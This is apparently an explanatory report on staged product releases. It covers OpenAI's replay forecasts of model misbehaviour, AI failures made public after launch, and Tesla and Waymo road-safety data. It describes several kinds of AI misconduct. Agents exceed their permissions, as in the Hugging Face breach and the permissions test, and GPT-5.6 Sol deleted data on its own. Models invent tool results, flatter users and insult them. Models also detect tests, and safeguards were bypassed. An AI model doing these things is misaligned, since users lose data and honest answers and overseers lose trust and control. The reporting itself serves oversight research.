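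No model in the series ever failed on the extremism prompts, so the prompts could not detect that the extremism rate in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1. Replay detected the rise but underestimated it. For sexual content in GPT-5.2, both methods predicted a fall, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the researchers could pick them out only afterwards, when they knew which rates had changed a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, including those in which little changed, replay got the direction of change right in 20 and the prompts did so in 16.

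The other, much simpler method assumed that each new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the model on which the researchers tested their forecasts most strictly, replay had no overall advantage over this assumption (p = 0.66, which means that results at least this favourable to replay would be common if neither method were better). Replay was closer to the truth in 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more but only three of the other nine. The table gives the three categories in which replay improved most on the previous model's rate, then the three in which it did worst.

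| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses a web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
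| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

Replay's success with the first behaviour is impressive because the rate had tripled. But its poor forecast for invented facts nearly cancelled out its good forecast for tools in the overall score. The largest error was for the browser trick, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". GPT-5.4 did it 21 times as often as they had predicted. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought this fault was nearly gone when it had become three times as common.

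The forecast for replies that encourage people to depend on the chatbot emotionally was also wrong, at 10.6 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 32.1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a smaller median error across all the forecasts, a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors at roughly ten times that.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but theirs did not. They suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since changed their software, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, most of the error came from engineering that OpenAI can improve, and less came from changes in what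 users asked. But the models in the study were similar and released within a few months of each other, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well replay would work for a model with very different abilities.

The figures above come from forecasts that OpenAI filed on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 was released, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to release it. OpenAI had filed a first set on 6 March, before the release, and then improved the simulation. It filed the second set a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Williams and colleagues report that the March forecasts beat the difficult prompts in seven of nine categories, which is promising but could easily be luck (p = 0.13). They disclose all this, along with two mistakes that had favoured their method and that they corrected after seeing the results.

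### Finding faults that nobody has named

Researchers can only forecast a kind of misbehaviour they have already identified, and noticing a new kind is harder. They have one example of a search for this. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and their automatic search later found it in a simulation of that release. This was easier than finding an unknown, rare problem, because they already knew about calculator hacking and it was fairly common.

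Ruling out rare faults is much harder than the rule of three suggests. With 700,000 conversations and no failures, the rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 233,000. But the researchers assumed that their search might miss a new fault that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new faults at once. On those assumptions, they calculated that they could rule out only new faults more common than about one in 35,000 conversations.

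An advantage of replay over ordinary tests is that models rarely recognise it as a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its behaviour came from a test, it identified 99% to 100% of those from ordinary tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would therefore have little reason to suspect one during a replay.

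Replay is harder for a model that acts as well as talks. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each of which depends on the state of files and networks at that moment. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In experiments with about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the response to each command. This model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past commands, and read-only access to network services. A third model then had to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

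OpenAI still uses the method for its newest models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Could replay replace part of a limited stage?

Replaying past conversations through a new model could probably replace the part of a small preview in which a company looks for fairly common faults in ordinary use. No user receives the new model's answers, and a company can quickly replay hundreds of thousands of conversations, which a preview of 1,000 people would need weeks to produce. The old and new models also answer the same messages, so a difference between them can't come from a difference between two groups of users. Before anyone outside OpenAI had GPT-5.6, the company used a replay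 to estimate how much forbidden content the model would produce. It expected about the same amount as before, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged that acceptable. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the change from testing models on difficult prompts to testing them on real traffic.

Some of what a limited release reveals is harder to learn by replaying old messages to a new model. A replay ends after one reply, so it can't include the user's reaction. In early trials, OpenAI found that simulating more turns didn't much improve its estimates of how often a single reply breaks a rule. Those estimates don't cover problems that develop over many conversations, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. People also wrote the old messages for an older model, so the archive lacks the new kinds of requests they will make once a model can do more.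 OpenAI says its method works only for behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault slightly rarer than that would still occur almost 5,000 times a day.

The measurements also depend on how openly the model reasons. To detect dishonesty and similar faults, the labelling model reads the reasoning the new model writes before it answers, and Williams and colleagues expect to miss more if future models reason less openly. That may already be happening, since OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol was. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's public work with tools for signs of misbehaviour. It describes replay as a complement to deliberate attacks on a model, not a replacement for them.

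OpenAI also does not yet routinely check its forecasts. It published estimates for GPT-5.5, but it changed the simulation so much before the next launch that it could not fairly compare them with what happened. It promises to do better in future. Until it does, the best evidence for replay is a single study by OpenAI, which invented the method. Williams and colleagues compared replay with difficult prompts and with the previous model's rates, but not with a limited preview of the same model. A company would need that comparison before shortening a preview.

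A company with no earlier product has no past conversations to replay. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. When the researchers tried it, their average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful to a regulator who has no other data. But replay depends on earlier public releases, because the users of one model supply the conversations that test the next. OpenAI has always claimed much the same for iterative deployment.

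### Does harm grow with the number of users?

Every calculation so far, like Google's error budget, assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users exposed. This is reasonable for most faults, where each failure hurts the person who ran into it and perhaps a few others.

Jones and colleagues argue that for the gravest risks, such as instructions for a chemical weapon, a single harmful answer to the wrong person may be a catastrophe. The company therefore has to consider how likely such a failure is to happen even once. A small group lowers that chance, but a preview with one malicious member could do more harm than a public release with none.

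The assumption that harm depends on the number of users fails when the model acts by itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any public release, so limiting the number of customers would have made no difference. A company's own staff may be few, but they often give a new model more access than any customer would. The harm then depends on how many tasks the model attempts and what it can reach during them.

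OpenAI has since built a test based on that breach. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for the public, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But even if a model passes 100 such trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. A company that gave it a thousand such tasks a day might then have to deal with 30 failures a day.

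## Failures the public found within days of release

The public often finds faults within days that a company's tests and first small group of users missed, and some of the best-known failures of AI products happened this way. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to repeat racist abuse. In 2022 Meta published Galactica, a model for writing scientific text, and took down the public demonstration within days because it invented facts and references. In 2024 Google temporarily stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Later that year Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, suggested putting glue on pizza. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in July 2025.

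The table gives dates for five other failures. Companies rarely say how many people experienced a fault, so the exposure column shows how many it could have reached.

| Product | Release | First public report | Correction | People exposed | Did an earlier stage show the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | February 2023, by waitlist | 23 November 2022, from a user in India | Limits on long conversations, February 2023 | Testers in more than 169 countries | Yes, a test in India |
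| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | New instructions on 27 April, rollback on 28–29 April | Up to 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT | Partly: some expert testers felt something was off |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | By 12 June | Withdrawn on 12 June, restored after 30 June with a new filter | Hundreds of millions, according to Anthropic | Not known |
| Meta's Muse Image, use of Instagram photos | 7 July 2026 | Within three days | Removed on 10 July | Adults with public Instagram accounts | Not known |
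| Image generator in Google Earth | 30 July 2026 | Within a day | Removed on 31 July | No figure | Not known |

### Bing's early warning

In February 2023, Microsoft let people on its waitlist try the new Bing, and the chatbot insulted some of them. Fortune (2023) reported that a disturbing conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, went viral, and that Microsoft and its partner OpenAI hurried to reassure the public. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty a day because long conversations confused the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*.

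A user in India had complained of the same behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The chatbot, then called Sydney, had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". The programmer Simon Willison read the thread the following February and recognised the arguing and the attempts to make users doubt themselves (Willison, 2023). The chatbot had also kept returning to an imaginary battle between its creator and "Sophia". Bloomberg (2023) found a complaint that Sydney, when asked how to send feedback about its performance, had replied that it did not learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior".

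Bloomberg relied only on users' reports of these replies. But the thread dates from a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so its author could not have copied the insults that became famous in February. Microsoft also confirmed that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature it had been testing for more than a year.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg that the earlier tests had helped to shape the new Bing, and Bloomberg reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to stop rude replies. If so, the tuning did not work well enough, and Microsoft still went ahead with a much larger test. Semafor reported a claim that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without complaints, and then an admission that the team had missed some cases. The claim of a year without complaints is hard to reconcile with months of work on the problem. Perhaps some staff were working on rude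 replies while others never saw the forum post.

The usual reviewers may not have known about the test either. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to examine systems before release. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Madhyamam Online, Microsoft went ahead in India without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Sam Altman did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's board, and one member, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Even an employee who read the complaint might not have been able to investigate it. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times, most teams at Microsoft had no access to the code or weights of OpenAI's models.

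One possible excuse for Microsoft is that the model had changed. In 2023 it described Sydney as based on "earlier models", and a company might reasonably expect a newer model to behave differently. But after the New Yorker article, Microsoft confirmed that it had used GPT-4 in the Indian tests, which it had at first denied. The reports don't establish which model wrote the replies of November 2022. If it was GPT-4, the excuse fails, because the small group had been testing much the same system as the public got.

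The test in India and the February preview revealed the same fault. An ordinary user reported it on a forum during the test, and a newspaper columnist wrote about it during the preview. Microsoft had not at first disclosed the Indian test, so outsiders could not ask what it had found. The company's summary of the preview's first week gave a 77% approval rate, which could not have shown how bad the worst conversations were.

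### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about a failed release. In under a year, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff assessed it separately.

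One change was to reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the high-scoring ones. OpenAI added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the influence of the main source of scores, which had limited flattery.

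The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on most of the offline tests, which use prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive questions, such as those about suicide. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots and staff had been discussing flattery in GPT-4o for some time.

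Experienced staff also tested the model in conversations they call "vibe checks". Some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody named flattery as the problem. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to the vague unease of a few experts, mainly because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

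A bigger A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used ChatGPT. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the test favored the same tendency that the training had strengthened. If people enjoy flattery, testing ten times as many of them would only measure that preference more precisely. The error was in what the company measured, whereas a larger sample helps when a small one misses rare faults by chance.

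The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ordinary users, AI experts and former executives were complaining that the model praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It started the rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

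Users had the flattering version of GPT‑4o for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had run an A/B test on a small group, but the rollout that followed took one day, and the signs of a problem became clear only on the Sunday, two days after it ended. If OpenAI had held the rollout at a tenth of its users for a week, far fewer people would have received the bad advice, provided that a tenth would have complained enough for OpenAI to notice.

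Fifty million people would probably have noticed the problem, because they could have compared answers in public. People in the A/B test could give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but they may not have known that they were trying a new model. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, so even after the full rollout users had to work out for themselves that something had changed.

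OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, to add tests for flattery, and to take the experts' impressions more seriously even when the numbers look good. In some cases, it would add an "alpha" stage for volunteers who want to comment directly. This small group would be more useful because its members would know they were testing something and could describe what bothered them. OpenAI also promised to publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

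On 29 October 2026, OpenAI gave people on its free and cheap plans a version of GPT-6 Luna that writes shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that this version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures OpenAI used, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set from 27.2 to 22.8. Its score on OpenAI's mental health test fell by about three points.

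This time OpenAI published the drawbacks itself, but it showed the increase in factual errors only in a chart. Mixed, a site that covers AI, pointed out that OpenAI did not compare how flattering the old and new versions were. Outsiders therefore have to take OpenAI's word that the new version flatters less.

### Other warnings before release

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July 2026, there were two reports that the model had permanently deleted data on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. Eric Provencher, an OpenAI employee, wrote that he had never seen anything like it. Yet the system card, the technical report OpenAI publishes with a model, describes a similar case. A user had allowed the model to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers), and when it couldn't find them,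 it substituted others. Two reports are thin evidence of how often this happened to customers, but Provencher's comment suggests that a company can document a fault without all of its staff knowing about it.

Four months later, people who had tried GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch complained that, despite its impressive benchmark results, it got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI said some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, outsiders did very little testing of the final version, because they had spent their time on an older one. Otherwise, the testers had found real faults and OpenAI launched the model anyway. The company did acknowledge that the experience of using the model could still be improved.

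### Faults that a few people could have found

The problem with Meta's Muse Image was apparent without testing the software. Users could tag any public Instagram account, and the program would use that person's photographs to make new pictures. Meta had automatically included every adult with a public account, as FOX 5 DC's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI photo feature after social media backlash* explains. People shared instructions for opting out, and Lindsay (2026) reports in *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* that the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined the protests. Meta announced the feature on a Tuesday and removed it that Friday, though Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, says it lasted a week.

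An ordinary canary release would have done little to contain this. If Meta had given the feature to 1% of its users, they could still have tagged anybody with a public account. Those users might also have enjoyed it, since the people with a reason to object were the owners of the photographs. Meta could have learned of their objections by asking a few dozen of them before the launch.

Grok caused a much worse version of the same problem in 2026, when people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Governments condemned it (Cuthbertson, 2026, *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children*). Here too, a trial that only asked users whether they were satisfied would have left out the people in the pictures.

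Google Earth's image generator let people create realistic pictures set in real places from a typed description. Journalists and researchers use Google Earth to check claims about wars and disasters, so disinformation specialists objected at once. According to Herald Business' *Google Earth pulls AI image-editing feature within a day over misinformation fears*, users posted fake images of bomb craters in Gaza and a car crash in Amsterdam, and the news agency AFP made a fake explosion in Paris in tests. Google had watermarked the images and kept them out of the ordinary map view, which protected other Google Earth users but not people who saw a screenshot on social media.

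Google withdrew AI image generation from Google Earth in less than 24 hours, saying that some shared images appeared to break its rules. It did not specify which kinds, according to The Indian Express' *Google rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth over policy violations*. A regional launch would not have prevented the harm, because a user in one country can make fake images of any other. A few researchers could have shown Google the problem in an afternoon.

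The fault in Fable 5 took more skill to find. Researchers at Amazon reportedly got around Anthropic's safeguards against the model helping with cyberattacks. The US government restricted access on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By then it had reached hundreds of millions of people, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Pygas (2026), *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic then built a new filter that it says stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but blocks more harmless requests.

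Amazon was already a partner in Project Glasswing, so Anthropic could have invited the same kind of expert to attack Fable's safeguards during a limited preview. They might not have found this technique in time, because success in such attacks depends partly on luck and persistence.

These failures look easier to foresee in hindsight than they were. Anyone can now think of asking Gemini for a picture of a German soldier from the 1940s, but Google's testers evidently didn't. Hindsight matters less in the Meta and Google Earth cases, because critics objected to the features almost as soon as they heard about them, and both companies could have described their plans to those critics first. A few scientists asking Galactica about their own subjects would probably have been enough to expose the problem, since each would have recognised invented papers.

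### Faults that needed a crowd

AI Overviews had the best example of a fault that took many users to find. People type a huge variety of questions into a search engine, and a summary can go wrong on a question nobody else has ever asked. The advice about glue seems to have come from an old joke on Reddit, and a tester would have found it only by asking a question about pizza that led the program to that comment. Google could have tested for the program's general tendency to treat jokes as advice, but users found the examples that made it obvious.

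Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a less clear case. Users helped cause the fault by encouraging one another to make it say offensive things, which a small group of friendly testers would have had no reason to do. But a few people hired to provoke it could have shown Microsoft what was likely to happen. Hired testers could also find many of the attacks that strangers later discover in public.

Expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but it took many people using ChatGPT in their own lives to identify the problem as flattery. OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. Its staff could not have learned about this change from prepared mathematics questions, but they might have learned about it from existing conversations, without releasing anything new.

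Wide release taught these companies something, but most of the failures above don't show that it was necessary. In several cases, the company could have learned the same thing by asking people likely to object, or by giving more weight to complaints it already had.

### Harm that stays out of the news

Like the famous software outages, the failures in the table are a biased sample. They became public quickly because other people could see at once what was wrong, often from a screenshot, so the table leaves out harms that build up over years. It also leaves out faults that a small group caught and the company fixed, because companies seldom announce them. Without those cases, the table can't show how often limited stages fail.

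Some serious harm also happens in private. In the autumn of 2026, Apple removed Talkie, an AI companion app with about 11 million monthly users, after the app allegedly sent sexual messages to children. Cuthbertson credits the discovery to investigations by ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. A child who receives such a message may be too ashamed to show it to anyone, or may not see that anything is wrong, so reporters had to look for the problem.

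Even GPT-4o's flattery might have gone unnoticed if it had increased gradually. On the last weekend of April 2025, people could compare ChatGPT with the version they had used a few days before. If OpenAI had instead made the model slightly more flattering in each of its five updates, users might have got used to it, and the company would have had no single update to undo.

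## Tesla's and Waymo's tests on public roads

Driving software can kill people who never chose to use it, so it is a harder test of staged rollouts than a chatbot is. Tesla and Waymo have both been widening access to their driving software since 2020. Tesla limited how many customers had the software, but let them use it on almost any road and relied on them to catch its mistakes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, limited where its cars could go and removed the human driver.

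### Tesla's beta, 2020 to 2023

Tesla sells an option called Full Self-Driving, which still requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In October 2020 a small group of customers whom Tesla considered careful drivers received a test version that could steer through city streets.

From autumn 2021 other buyers could apply. The car rated their driving on such things as hard braking and following too closely, and Tesla admitted the people with the best Safety Scores first. This protected the public, since an attentive driver is more likely to stop the software from doing something dangerous. It also made the testers a poor guide to later users, because they were Tesla's most careful customers and were trying to impress the company.

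The limited stage worked well that October, when fewer than 12,000 cars had the software. A new version gave false collision warnings and sometimes braked unnecessarily. Owners complained, and Tesla put them back on the previous version within about a day.

In November 2022 Tesla dropped the score and opened the beta to everyone in North America who had paid for it. Three months later, under pressure from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it recalled about 363,000 cars. They could go straight on from a turn-only lane, roll through stop signs, enter junctions on a yellow light without enough care, and adjust too slowly to a new speed limit. Tesla fixed the problems with a software update.

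A small group of drivers was enough to find any of these faults. Drivers come to stop signs every day, so the early testers had two years to notice the car rolling through them. Keeping the group small limited how many people the faults could hurt, but Tesla still widened the release before fixing them, and it didn't need any outside body's approval.

### The investigations of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. In one, a 2021 Model Y using the software struck and killed a pedestrian. The software relies only on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor, but NHTSA found evidence that some warnings came too late or not at all, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it opens when a defect looks real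 and serious, and extended it to more than 3.2 million cars.

Another investigation, from October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and followed drivers' reports that the software ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road. The first 58 reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers the cars can't drive themselves. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that many of the drivers say the cars gave no warning before behaving erratically.

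Outsiders have trouble following these cases. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility case were either completely blacked out or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) described further deaths in the agency's records. The redactions make it hard to tell what part the software played in those deaths.

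### What supervised miles can show

Tesla advertises that cars using its software have far fewer serious collisions than human drivers. This comparison measures the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 mistakes in 100. That leaves one crash per million miles. If drivers get used to the software and correct only 95 in 100, there are five crashes per million miles, although the software hasn't changed. Even if Tesla then halves the software's mistakes, there are 2.5 crashes per million miles, still more than at the start.

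We can't tell from the crash totals which of these is happening. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed among Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. Motorhead is a critic of Tesla. The share of miles driven in cities, where driving is harder, had also risen from 36% to 42%, which could account for part of the increase. A count of how often drivers had to take over, and why, would be much more informative about the software.

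### Waymo, city by city

Waymo enters a new city with closed-course trials, then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). At first trained staff sit at the wheel. Later the cars carry employees and selected riders with no one at the wheel, and finally anyone with the app. Phoenix reached that last step in October 2020, the month Tesla's beta began. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By May 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week in 11 American markets, though only five were broadly open to the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*

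Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles without a driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was to blame, using the reports that NHTSA requires it to file. It takes the human rate from police records in the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. By this measure, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. The previous edition, Waymo's *From the road* (2026), covered 220 million miles and had almost the same result.

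The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo responds that there are no good figures for how far sober people drive. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Still, anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and only a very large error in the human rate would close a 95% gap.

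### How many miles are enough?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, used the rule of three to work out how far self-driving cars must drive before their maker can claim that they are as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate gives about 275 million miles. If a fleet covers that distance without a single death, its maker can be 95% confident that its cars kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

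Less severe events are more common, so a company can learn about them sooner. The table compares Kalra and Paddock's figure with the same calculation for the human crash rates that Waymo uses.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death (United States) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a death or serious injury (Waymo's cities) | 0.21 | 14 million |
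| Crash that sets off an airbag (Waymo's cities) | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury (Waymo's cities) | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they don't settle whether Waymo's death rate is lower than human drivers'. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a death or serious injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. If one person died in each of the three, the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the national rate. If nobody died, Waymo would almost have passed the test. The difference between three and 58 is still strong evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles, so the total combines results from different versions.

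### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's comparison doesn't cover freeways, because the figures for human drivers exclude them. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in November 2025. It offered them first to riders who had signed up to try new features (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025).

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo near Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April this happened five more times. A safety committee at Waymo began reviewing these cases the next day, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Freeway service evidently continued, because on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars. It began sending out new software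 on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

The repair wasn't good enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. One of its cars had also tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were slowing the traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless service there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in every state and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, this time without a permanent fix.

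The autumn incidents in closed lanes involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in a table of crashes. Because Waymo owns the cars, it could take them all off the freeways at once. But it had staged the launch by rider, and the choice of riders does not affect how a car handles roadworks. If trained staff had stayed at the wheel until the cars had encountered a few hundred closed lanes, Waymo would have tested the ability that failed.

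Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day. That would be unusual for seven unconnected human drivers, but it is expected of cars running the same software. Because such failures come in groups, the rule of three gives too much confidence in a fleet like this.

Waymo's other recent recalls also involve situations that are unusual for a car but easy for a person. Its cars started moving again while a school bus's lights were still flashing, drove into flooded lanes after slowing down for the water, and failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. The flood recall shows how fast Waymo can react. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that an empty car entered a flooded road on 20 April 2026 and that Waymo temporarily restricted its whole fleet the same day.

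### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla used a method similar to Waymo's when it removed the driver from its cars. Its employees tried a ride service with supervised cars in early 2025. In June 2025 it opened rides to the public in about 20 square miles of Austin, with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began removing those employees. In June about 50 of its cars operated in the city, compared with more than 250 of Waymo's, according to ARY News' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). The service area then grew from about 272 to 690 square miles between the start of November and 2 December, and the fleet had passed 10 million driverless miles across all its cities, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs*.

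In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it under federal safety standards on the first day of commercial service, and in October the agency took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Tesla now talks of letting customers' own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

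Only driverless miles can show how the software performs without a human supervisor. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if that means there were no injury crashes, the rule of three would allow a true rate of up to 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, about twice the human rate in Waymo's cities.

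Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, is much better evidence. It covers 3.1 million miles without an injury, and Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If its cars had injury crashes as often as human drivers, the chance of having none would be about one in 9,000. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* lists zero pedestrians or cyclists hit, but human drivers would have hit an average of only about 0.5 over that distance, and would have hit none about 60% of the time. Tesla's robotaxis also keep mainly to slower roads and mostly avoid highways.

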